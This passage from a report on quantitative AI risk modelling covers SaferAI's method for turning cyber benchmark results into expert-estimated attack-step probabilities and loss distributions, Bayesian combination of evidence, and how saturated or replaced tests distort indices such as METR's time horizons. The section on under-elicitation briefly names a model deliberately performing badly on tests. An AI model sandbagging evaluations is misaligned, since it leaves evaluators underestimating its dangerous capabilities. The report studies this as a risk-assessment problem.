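4. Choose the key risk indicators. Each parameter gets the benchmark whose tasks most resemble it.
5. Map the benchmark to the parameter. Experts estimate the parameter's value if attackers had an AI model at each of several levels of the benchmark.
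6. Simulate the whole chain many times, to turn the separate estimates into a range for the total risk.

In the second step, the analysts have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But an expert who estimates "gaining access to the network" as a whole can consider every way in, while a list of specific techniques will leave some out. Experts may also picture different versions of the same narrow step, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen.

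To check their reviewers for the baseline, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasoning. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but they tested only one expert, who might have missed subtler ones.

The mapping from benchmark results to parameter values is the unusual part. The experts get about five tasks from a benchmark, ranked by difficulty. For each task, they assume that it is the hardest one an AI model can solve in more than nine attempts out of ten, and estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete the step. They also give the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the truth lies between them, then discuss the answers as a group and revise them. The estimates form a curve, so when a developer releases a new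 AI model, the analyst can use its benchmark result to find the parameter value without asking the experts again. SaferAI also uses AI systems as simulated experts, because human ones are scarce.

Murray and colleagues accept uplift trials, red-team findings and incident reports as indicators in principle, but they prefer benchmarks, partly because the mapping can then cover AI models that do not exist yet.

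### Required steps and alternative routes

As with the earlier example of finding a flaw and writing code for it, the chance that every required step succeeds is a product:

P(all steps succeed) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Each probability here is the chance that a step works once the earlier ones have. If any one of several routes is enough, and the attacker can try them all, the formula is different:

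P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₘ)

Suppose a criminal group must get into a company's network and then encrypt its files. It can get in either by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw works | 30% | 50% |
| Tricking an employee works | 20% | 40% |
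| The group gets in by either route | 44% | 70% |
| It encrypts the files once inside | 50% | 60% |
| The attack succeeds | 22% | 42% |
| Number of groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Damage per successful attack | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $11 million | $30 million |

Without AI, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44, and the chance of a successful attack is 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. With AI, the expected loss is about 2.7 times as high, because a higher success rate multiplies it by 1.9 and the larger number of groups and attempts multiplies it by another 1.4. An index of hacking skill would not include the increase in groups and attempts.

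The order of the calculation matters because both routes lead to the same encryption step. Treating them as two complete attacks, with success rates of 15% and 10%, would give 23.5% instead of 22%, because encryption could then fail on one route and work on the other against the same company. The formula for alternative routes also assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. If every company whose employees fall for tricks also left flaws unpatched, the second route would add nothing, and the chance of getting in would be 30% instead of 44%.

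Sometimes an attacker can try only one route, because a failed attempt would alert the target. SaferAI treats this as a separate case. If the group picks its better route, its chance of success is 15% without AI and 30% with it.

The effect of a test result in this structure depends on the other steps. Raising the success rate of tricking employees from 20% to 30% raises the chance of getting in from 44% to 51%. If exploiting a flaw already worked 90% of the time, the same improvement would raise that chance only from 92% to 93%. A weighted average would count the ten-point improvement equally in both cases.

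The same thing happens with models A and B in biology. An attack might require a workable plan and then successful laboratory work, with baseline chances of 30% and 20%. Experts judge from the benchmarks that A would raise the chance of a workable plan to 90% and B to 60%. In the uplift trial, the chance of laboratory success is 24% with A and 40% with B. The chance that the whole attack works then rises from 6% to 22% with A and 24% with B, which is nearly the same. But if the trial's volunteers also had to write their own plans, the trial already covers both steps, and adding the benchmarks would count the planning twice. The chance that the whole attack works would then be 20% without AI, 24% with A and 40% with B.

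### From estimates to a range of losses

The Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from the range that expert gave, and calculates the total loss. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of losses.

Each run uses a single expert's estimates because estimates from the same person tend to be correlated. Suppose a pessimist expects 300 attackers and a 40% success rate, and an optimist expects 100 attackers and 10%. If each attacker makes one attempt, the pessimist predicts 120 successes and the optimist 10, for an average of 65. If the computer instead chose an expert separately for each number, the average would fall to 50, and the most worrying combination (300 attackers and a 40% success rate) would come up in a quarter of the runs instead of half.

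People usually report the value they find most likely, which can be far below the average when bad outcomes have a long tail. For amounts such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks an attack most likely costs $200,000 but could cost between $100,000 and $2 million, the mean is about $483,000. With the same best guess but a range of $100,000 to $300,000, the mean is $200,000.

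The resulting distribution describes how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not the chance of a catastrophe in a particular year. An expected yearly loss of $5 million could mean losing $5 million every year or having a 1% chance each year of losing $500 million. These cases are very different under a risk tolerance like the one in the earlier example from Campos and colleagues. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately because their estimates probably understate them.

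### Nine risk models for hacking

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from an amateur redirecting invoices with phishing emails to a state stealing weapons designs. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, flooding a bank's website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power utilities.

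They considered 24 cyber benchmarks and rejected most, often because the questions were multiple-choice or another AI system did the grading. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, which is a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. To represent the best AI available, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench (55% of tasks) and those of OpenAI's Codex, running the o3 model, on BountyBench (12.5%), so the "current" AI in these risk models is a composite of two systems.

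In the baseline for ransomware against a small company, the most likely success rates are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 65% for spreading through the network. Four other steps are at 85% or 90%, and the two parts of the final stage are at 80% and 30%. Multiplied together, these give an overall success rate of about 2%. With every step at the low end of its range, the result would be about 0.02%, and with every step at the high end, about 21%. The simulation rarely produces such extremes, but moderate uncertainty about each of the ten steps still makes the overall estimate very uncertain.

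To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not estimate AI's effect on steps with a baseline of 85% or more. This is reasonable for any single step, since raising 85% to 100% would increase the attack's success rate by only 18%. However, this scenario has four such steps, with a combined success rate of 59%. An AI model that made all four certain to succeed would raise the attack's success rate by about 70%, and the risk model would not include this increase.

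For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, and significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI models have improved a great deal at hacking since then, so the estimates for the hypothetical AI are probably closer to the situation in 2026. No single parameter explained most of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause. Some estimates reflected the view that more attacks would attract the police.

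In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts thought that current tools might mislead skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Under the formula for the mean, a narrower range can cut the expected damage by more than half even if the best guess doesn't change, so at least part of the apparent fall comes from the method.

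Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and their estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of amounts, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The nine human experts also disagreed with each other most about these amounts.

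Their discussion helps to explain this. Some pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is not technical. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and better code from an AI model does not remove that obstacle. Others thought that newcomers could reuse old published ransomware without joining a gang, and neither benchmark can show which view is right.

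Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They consider the results more suitable for comparisons, such as which step to defend first. The method can be proved wrong, because one of the models predicts that each ransomware gang will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice.

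### One benchmark for each parameter

Several tests may be relevant to the same step, but this method can use only one benchmark for each parameter because the experts have to imagine an AI model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. This requires ranking all the tasks by difficulty in a single list, and nobody knows how to rank a Cybench puzzle against a real flaw from BountyBench.

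The experts could consider every combination of results instead, but the work would grow quickly. If each benchmark has five levels, a parameter needs five estimates with one benchmark, 25 with two and 125 with three. The ransomware scenario has ten parameters to estimate, so each expert would go from 50 estimates per round to 250 and then 1,250. Even with one benchmark, the work can take up to a month part-time.

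Real AI models also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, even on a single benchmark. SaferAI had an AI system rank 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest in several ways, then merged the rankings. Codex had solved five of the tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To convert these results into a single capability level, Murray and colleagues added the five ranks, which gives 113, and found the longest run of ranks starting at 1 with a sum no higher than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. Codex had failed twelve of those 14 tasks and solved three harder ones.

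Some parameters have no suitable benchmark. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, yet the scenario with the largest estimated increase from current AI was the amateur phishing attack. The simulated experts justified this estimate by citing AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information on targets. The benchmark result indicated little more than that the system was generally capable. The human experts had the same difficulty with ransom negotiations. Several doubted that models good at coding are still likely to be good at persuasion, because developers now train them heavily on technical tasks.

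Murray and colleagues suggest solving this with a latent-variable model. An analyst would first combine the benchmarks into one underlying ability, as in the previous section. Experts would then estimate each parameter at five levels of that ability, however many benchmarks there were, which would reduce the 125 estimates to five. But an AI model with an ability of 1.2 is much harder to picture than one that solves a particular puzzle, so each level would need a description of typical tasks. Even then, a single ability would be a poor guide to steps that depend on both coding and persuasion. For now, SaferAI divides parameters into narrower parts that one benchmark can cover.

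A commenter on SaferAI's forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* raised a more basic objection, that it would be better to describe the AI model in detail and ask experts directly how likely the attacker is to succeed. The experts could then use all the evidence at once, and small errors would not multiply. In a ten-step model, overestimating each step by 10% makes the total 2.6 times too high. SaferAI acknowledged in its reply that some experts had found a benchmark task irrelevant to the step they were estimating. It is adding realistic simulated networks, records of what AI models did during tests, and incident data. However, a direct estimate applies to only one AI model, and the experts would have to repeat it for the next. A step-by-step model also shows where two experts differ when their totals disagree by a factor of ten.

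*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, models the risk from programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. It divides the risk into three broad parts (the attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage) and identifies one main bottleneck, which is finding flaws in widely used software that let a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. If GovAI is right about the bottleneck, a test of that skill is more useful than a general hacking score, and evaluators know which result to look for first.

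### When testing misses what a model can do

Every parameter in SaferAI's risk models depends on the same few test results. If the testers gave the AI model too little time or poor tools, its measured ability will be too low, a problem known as under-elicitation. Its measured ability will also be too low if the model deliberately performs badly. Either problem would make all the parameters too low in every scenario.

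Errors that share a cause do not cancel out. Suppose an analyst multiplies four parameters, each of which could be wrong by about 20% in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, the product will typically be wrong by about 40%. But if all four are 20% too low because of the same failed test, the true risk is 2.4 times the estimate. Adding more scenarios or more experts would not correct this error.

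Murray and colleagues propose adding under-elicitation to the risk model as a common cause linked to all the parameters. Each run of the simulation would first draw whether the testers had missed some of the AI model's ability and, if so, read every parameter from a higher level of the curve. They expect the probability of under-elicitation to matter more than any other number in the risk model. This is plausible, because if there is a 30% chance that the testers missed something, and the true risk in that case is five times the estimate, the expected loss is 0.7 + (0.3 × 5) = 2.2 times the original figure.

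The companion paper has a similar problem. SaferAI took its BountyBench result from the paper that introduced the benchmark. The benchmark's leaderboard did not yet include newer systems, and Murray and colleagues say this probably makes the estimated effect of current AI too low.

Two other assumptions have the opposite effect. The nine risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. An analyst could weight the AI's effect by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the ransomware example above, if only half of the attackers managed this, the expected loss would be about $21 million, roughly halfway between the figures with and without AI. Better defences could lower it further. All nine models share these assumptions, so agreement among their results is not evidence that the results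 are right.

### Updating a probability with different kinds of evidence

The SaferAI method has no established way to use both a benchmark and an uplift trial to estimate the same parameter. Bayesian updating does this by starting from a probability and adjusting it for each new result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses this approach with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that SaferAI also uses for its simulations. The paper lists benchmarks, simulated computer networks and risk-scoring tools as possible evidence.

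The calculation uses odds instead of probabilities. Each result has a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the AI model gives meaningful uplift) / P(result if it does not)

An evaluator can update the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of each result. Suppose the evaluator thinks, before any tests, that there is a 20% chance that model A gives novices meaningful uplift, so the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Its scores on the two benchmarks each favour uplift by 4 to 1. Its trial found no significant gain, which counts 3 to 1 against uplift. If the three results are independent, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 4 / 3 = 1.33, and the probability is 57%.

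But both benchmarks test knowledge, and an AI model that does well on one will usually do well on the other. If the second adds nothing to the first, its ratio is 1. The odds are then 0.25 × 4 / 3 = 0.33, and the probability is 25%. The truth is probably in between. Suppose that among AI models that did well on the first benchmark, 95% of those that give uplift also do well on the second, compared with 60% of those that don't give uplift. The second benchmark's ratio is then about 1.6, and the probability is 35%.

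| How the second benchmark relates to the first | Its ratio | Probability that A gives uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 57% |
| Overlaps with it | 1.6 | 35% |
| Repeats it | 1 | 25% |

The main danger of this method is counting the same evidence twice, which is easy to do. A developer that starts from a 20% probability of uplift and reports ten similar benchmarks, each favouring uplift 2 to 1, could reach odds of 256 to 1 by treating them as independent.

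For the trial, at least, an evaluator can calculate the ratio. Suppose each group has 80 people, 20% succeed without AI, and a gain of 17 percentage points counts as meaningful uplift. The trial would miss such a gain about 32% of the time, while an AI model that gives no help would show no significant gain 97.5% of the time, so a null result favors no uplift by about 3 to 1. If a gain of 10 points counts as meaningful, the trial would miss it 69% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.4. If only a gain of 20 points counts, the ratio is about 5. The weight of a null result therefore depends on how much uplift the evaluator considers meaningful.

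Model B's volunteers improved significantly, from 20% to 40%. With the 17-point definition, a significant gain has a 68% chance if the model gives uplift and a 2.5% chance if it does not, a ratio of 27 to 1 in favour of uplift. If B's middling benchmark scores are equally likely with or without uplift, the probability that it gives uplift is 87%. Even if each benchmark independently counted 2 to 1 against uplift, the probability would be 63%, which is higher than A's under any of the three assumptions. The average of the four components ranked A higher, but in this calculation the trial counts for much more because it measures the outcome in question.

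The ratios for benchmarks have a much weaker basis. To estimate one, an evaluator needs AI models that have been tested both on the benchmark and in an uplift trial, and few have. In a hypothetical set of ten such models, five gave uplift. Four of those five scored above 80% on the benchmark, as did one of the other five. The ratio is 4 to 1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 24, so the benchmark might carry no information about uplift. Without the second benchmark, A's probability would be 5% at the low end of that interval and 67% at the high end.

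Without such data, the ratios have to come from expert judgement, as SaferAI's parameters do. A panel could estimate how often a harmless AI model would reach a given score, but its members would be guessing about the same unobserved relationship. The starting probability is also a judgement. If it were 5% instead of 20%, A's probability would be between 7% and 22%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes a field with few published methods, in which benchmarks, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and partial risk estimates remain largely separate. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on testing how well panels of simulated experts estimate risks. More trials on AI models that already have benchmark scores would probably help most, since each one would directly check both the ratios and the experts' estimates.

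## What happens when a test saturates or is replaced

Every way of combining results depends on tests that can tell one model from another. As models improve, tests saturate, meaning the best models score so near the top that the tests no longer separate them. Evaluators usually respond by moving to a harder test, but its scores are on a different scale from the old test's.

### How a saturated test affects an index

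Model A scores 0.95 on the knowledge benchmark and 0.90 on the protocol benchmark, and its index is 0.60 with four equal weights. A successor with perfect scores on both benchmarks would raise the index by less than 0.04 through those gains. For model B, which scores 0.60 on both, a successor with perfect scores would raise the index by 0.20. The two benchmarks still carry half the weight in A's index, but they can contribute less than a tenth of the increase needed to reach 1.

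The uplift trial and the red-team rating then account for almost all further changes in the index. With 80 volunteers per group, one standard error in the trial shifts the index by about 0.04. Random variation in the trial could therefore cancel out the entire gain that A's successor made on the benchmarks, or produce a false gain of the same size.

Saturation has different effects under other formulas. In a product or a minimum, when one component is near 1, the result depends almost entirely on the others. In a maximum, a saturated component keeps the index near the top permanently, which is cautious but doesn't help compare new models. With a latent-variable model, the analyst learns little from questions that strong models almost always get right. In a risk model like SaferAI's, the experts' estimates stop at the hardest task in the benchmark, so every model that solves all the tasks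 gets the same value.

Faulty questions can hide saturation by lowering the highest achievable score. With a maximum of 60%, as in the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath, a chart of raw scores would seem to show plenty of room for improvement even if the best models had reached that maximum.

The damage from saturation depends on how many tests an index has and how quickly evaluators add harder ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated the capability of 782 models from 64 benchmarks to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. Frontier models scored within 2 points of the ceiling on one benchmark, within 5 points on three and within 10 on six. The estimates were most precise for the strongest models, contrary to Zhu's expectation, because developers and leaderboards run more tests on them. The median standard error was 0.084 in the strongest fifth of models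 and 0.187 in the weakest fifth.

### Six ways to respond

An evaluator whose test has saturated has six options, which differ in how they affect published scores and a threshold set at a fixed index value.

| Response | Effect on past values | Effect on a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test | None | Keeps its meaning, but growth in the saturated ability barely moves a model towards it |
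| Treat top scores as lower bounds | Top scores become "at least" | Can show that a model has crossed it, but not that a very strong model hasn't |
| Drop the test | Old and new values no longer match unless the evaluator recalculates the old ones | Applies to a different mix of evidence |
| Swap in a new test without linking | Old values stay, but on a different scale from new ones | Loses its meaning at the date of the swap |
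| Link the new test to the old | None | Keeps its meaning, with some added error |
| Re-estimate the whole series | Any value can change | Needs resetting after each new estimate |

Keeping a saturated test is reasonable if all scores near its ceiling are equally worrying. For example, if experts believe that a model that scores 95% on a knowledge benchmark already knows everything a novice would need, it doesn't matter that the benchmark can't measure further gains.

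A lower bound is useful only if the scale extends beyond what the test can measure. On A's scale from 0 to 1, a score of "at least 0.95" means between 0.95 and 1.00, so the true index could be at most about 0.01 higher. A latent scale has no maximum, so the same score is compatible with any ability above a certain point, and the evaluator can use harder tests to place the model.

Dropping a test can reverse a ranking. Without the knowledge benchmark, and with equal weights on the other three components, A's index falls from 0.60 to 0.48 and B's falls from 0.55 to 0.53, so B now looks more dangerous than A. If the threshold were 0.58, the change would move A from above it to below it without any new evidence about A.

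Replacing a test without linking the old scores to the new ones can make a more capable model look less capable. Suppose a harder knowledge benchmark replaces the old one, and model A's successor scores 0.75 on it while matching A on everything else. The successor's index is 0.55, lower than the 0.60 that A got with the old test. A might have scored only 0.50 on the new test, for an index of 0.49, but readers won't know this unless the evaluator runs the new test on A.

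### Linking an old test to a new one

Linking puts scores from two tests on one scale, using models that took both. Testing agencies have long done this for exams, either by repeating some questions from one year to the next or by giving one group of students both versions. Linking can also connect tests that differ more, while the term "equating" strictly applies only to exams built to the same plan.

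Price statisticians have a similar problem when shoppers stop buying the goods in an index. They price the old and new baskets in the same month and chain the price changes together. If the old basket's price rises by 10% up to June and the new one's rises by 5% afterwards, the index goes from 100 to 110 and then to 115.5, even if the new basket costs twice as much.

The example below uses three invented AI models and the logistic curve described earlier, with a slope of 1 for both tests.

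| Model (invented figures) | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| K | 80% | 20% |
| L | 95% | 45% |
| M | not taken | 80% |

The link through K works as follows:

1. K's 80% places it 1.39 units above the difficulty of the old test, because ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.
2. Its 20% places it 1.39 units below the difficulty of the new test. The new test is therefore 2.77 units harder.
3. M's 80% places it 1.39 units above the difficulty of the new test, which is 4.16 units above that of the old one.
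4. At 4.16, M would be expected to score 98% on the old test.

K and M both scored 80%, so an index that swapped the tests without linking them would treat the two models as equal, even though M's odds of getting an old question right are 16 times K's. Converting M's result back to an old-test percentage would recreate the ceiling, so the evaluator should report M's log-odds of 4.16 instead.

Linking through L instead gives a different result. L scored 95% on the old test, which places it 2.94 units above that test's difficulty, and 45% on the new test, which places it 0.20 units below that test's difficulty. The gap between the tests is then 3.15 units, and M is at 4.53. The 0.37 difference between the two estimates of M is link error, the part of a result that depends on which models the evaluator used to connect the tests. If the threshold were 4.3, M would be below it when linked through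 K and above it when linked through L.

Chance could easily explain the difference if the tests are short. With 100 questions in each test, the standard error is about 0.35 for the gap estimated from K and about 0.50 for the gap estimated from L. The error is larger for L because L scored near the top of the old test, where one lucky answer makes a big difference in units. If the evaluator weights the two gaps by their precision, K gets two-thirds of the weight and M ends up at 4.28, just under the threshold.

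With 2,000 questions in each test, a difference of 0.37 would be too large to be chance. One explanation would be that L had seen some of the old questions in training. If L would have scored 90% without that help, the gap is 2.40 units and M is at 3.78. A leak of old questions therefore makes the new test look harder than it is and every later model look stronger.

Another explanation is that the new test has a different slope. Estimating the slope from K and L together gives 0.76 and puts M at 5.03, higher than either link did. All of these estimates except the one that assumes a leak imply that M would score between 98% and just over 99% on the old test, so giving M that test would not help much in choosing between them. A third test of intermediate difficulty would help more.

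Testing M on more questions does not reduce link error, and the same error affects the score of every later model that takes only the new test. Errors build up over successive replacements. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.35, the combined standard error after four replacements is about 0.7. The best link models score in the middle range on both tests, and an evaluator should test several of them before the old test becomes too easy for all available models.

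### What swapping tests did to a public index

Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results that measures general ability rather than danger. The company has changed its tests repeatedly during 2026. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, version 4.0 replaced tests that the top models had mastered, and the top models scored 50 or below on the new scale. By August, Claude Opus 5 had scored 63 on version 4.1.1, and in September it scored 51 on version 4.3.

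In version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests, updated a fourth test and recalculated its published scores. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points.

The September versions changed the tests themselves. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond because it had saturated, and added two tests of professional work. The company had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major releases. In version 4.3, released within days, the company moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and replaced a banking benchmark with one on office automation. The weights of the two slots stayed the same.

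Suppose a regulator had set a threshold of 60 in August. Opus 5 would have been above it with a score of 63. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have been below it with a score of 53 on version 4.3, although it scored higher than Opus 5 on that version.

The regulator could try to convert the threshold of 60 using Opus 5's scores. Opus 5 lost 12 points, which would lower the threshold to 48, while scaling by the ratio of its two scores would give 48.6. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, just below both figures. But the two version changes did not affect all models equally. Astra led Sol by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 points on version 4.3, so the last change alone affected their scores differently by about 2 points. If the right adjustment for Sol were 14 points instead of 12, the threshold would be 46 and Sol would be above it.

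Astra leads Sol by 6 points on version 4.3, and 1.9 of those points come from the new Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10%. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Sol scored 39.9%. A harder test can legitimately widen a gap that the old one had compressed, but a reader of the index can't tell whether this happened or the index now measures something different.

The next major version changed the tests again, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same model a score of 57. One of the tests in version 5.0.1 uses Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Ratings of this kind have no built-in ceiling, because a better model can always win more comparisons as long as the judges can still see the difference. To include them in a weighted average, Artificial Analysis converts them to a 0–1 scale:

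component = (rating − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The company freezes a model's rating when it adds the model, so later comparisons do not change that rating. The formula creates a new ceiling at a rating of 2,500. The company says that it may change the reference values as models improve, which would change how many index points a given rating is worth.

### Anchor benchmarks and full re-estimation

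Zhu's method for joining old and new tests starts with anchor benchmarks, which are tests with results for models from different periods. He fitted ten of them first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. This prevents a new benchmark with only a few results from distorting the scale that connects older and newer models.

Zhu chose the anchor benchmarks using a rule he had fixed beforehand. Each benchmark needed at least ten scores from models released before July 2024, at least ten from later models, and a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points among the later scores. GPQA Diamond qualified, and Zhu used it to set the origin and unit of the whole scale. Artificial Analysis dropped the same test from its index because it was saturated. Both decisions are sensible, since a test that no longer separates the top models can still place them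 on the same scale as weaker ones. Epoch AI added a harder mathematics test when MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, was nearing saturation, and its capabilities index still includes both.

Any defect in the fixed anchors passes into the scale. Developers reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks. Zhu checked whether models of equal estimated ability but different release years did equally well on each anchor. Six of the nine anchors he could check failed. This pattern is consistent with leaked questions, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

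Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. The ranking of 496 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 means identical order), but the spacing between models changed a good deal. Using the best estimate of each model's capability, the estimated annual fall in the price of AI at constant quality dropped from about 59% to about 32%. Under the method he had chosen in advance to allow for uncertainty in capability, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

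A stable ranking of models does not make a threshold on a danger index safe. A rule such as "test further if a model is half a unit above the last one" depends on the distances between scores, which can change when an evaluator removes or replaces an anchor. Zhu's paper also had a break of the kind that linking should detect. The first version included August 2026, the only month with prices from a different source, and estimated a fall of about 52% a year. Zhu later noticed that the 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero. He ended the series in July, which reduced his main estimate to about 40% a year.

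Epoch AI re-estimates its whole capabilities index instead of holding anchors fixed. The index used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 in a later edition. Any model's value can change between editions, except for the two models that fix the scale. Re-estimating makes good use of new evidence about old models, but a developer who sets a threshold at 155 needs to specify the edition or recalculate the threshold for each new edition.

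Epoch AI treats the corrected version of FrontierMath as a separate benchmark from the original, and if a model has taken both, only the corrected score counts. This avoids counting nearly the same problems twice. But no model then contributes scores on both versions, so comparing them depends entirely on other benchmarks.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate is one of the clearest examples of saturation in a test used to assess danger. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI. In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite with one of 228 tasks, having added 73, removed 15 and updated 53 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

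| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on the new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times GPT-4's on the new one. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. GPT-5 would have been below a three-hour threshold in 2025 and above it in January 2026. The estimated doubling time of the best models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one.

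METR thinks that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity. It considers the improvement worth this drawback. The added long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times the estimate on the new one.

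METR had also moved to different testing software, which could have caused part of the change. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, each with both the old and new software. On the new tasks, each model's two estimates differed by at most three minutes. When replacing any test, it is good practice to check one change at a time, because a later reader cannot separate the effects.

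METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on the new suite, partly because some were no longer available and the oldest would have needed major changes to their tools. For its trend since 2019, it kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new series without linking the two scales. The doubling time came out at 196 days, the same as before. But both versions of GPT-4 had lower horizons on the new suite, and if the three older models' horizons had fallen too, the doubling time would be shorter.

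METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite "nearly saturated". In March, METR corrected an error that had a growing effect as models neared the end of the suite. Its calculation had included a penalty on steep curves, which made the fitted curves slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower GPT-5's horizon from 214 minutes to 171, back below the three-hour threshold.

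METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined how much other reasonable modelling choices would change the time horizon estimates. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on the suite, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success would lower this to 9 hours, even though the model's record would improve. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve is steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. When a model is near the limit of a suite, its results on short tasks therefore affect the estimate of how it performs on day-long ones.

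A few tasks can also change a model's time horizon substantially. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably real.

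The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks probably rank among the longest because researchers overestimated them, which would make the strongest models' estimated horizons too long.

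In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. An evaluator who uses time horizons in a composite could record a model that measures above this limit as "about 16 hours or more". This would be enough to show that the model passes an eight-hour threshold, but not whether it passes a 40-hour one.

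### When the replacement measures something else

Linking an old test to its replacement only makes sense if both measure the same ability. That is a reasonable assumption when an evaluator replaces easy hacking exercises with harder ones of the same kind. Epoch AI's hacking index relied on this assumption to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. It is less reasonable when the new test requires skills that the old one left out, such as carrying out a whole attack instead of exploiting one known flaw. A model could then place very differently on the new test because the two tests measure different skills, and putting both on one scale would treat that difference as error.

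In biology, the natural replacement for a saturated knowledge benchmark may be a more practical test, but the estimated difficulty of the new test depends on whether it is linked to the old one through A or B. If we treat their results as test scores with a slope of 1, the protocol benchmark is 0.75 units harder than the knowledge benchmark when linked through A and equally hard when linked through B, which is a moderate disagreement. The disagreement is larger for the uplift trial, where the gap is 5.14 units through A and 0.41 through B.

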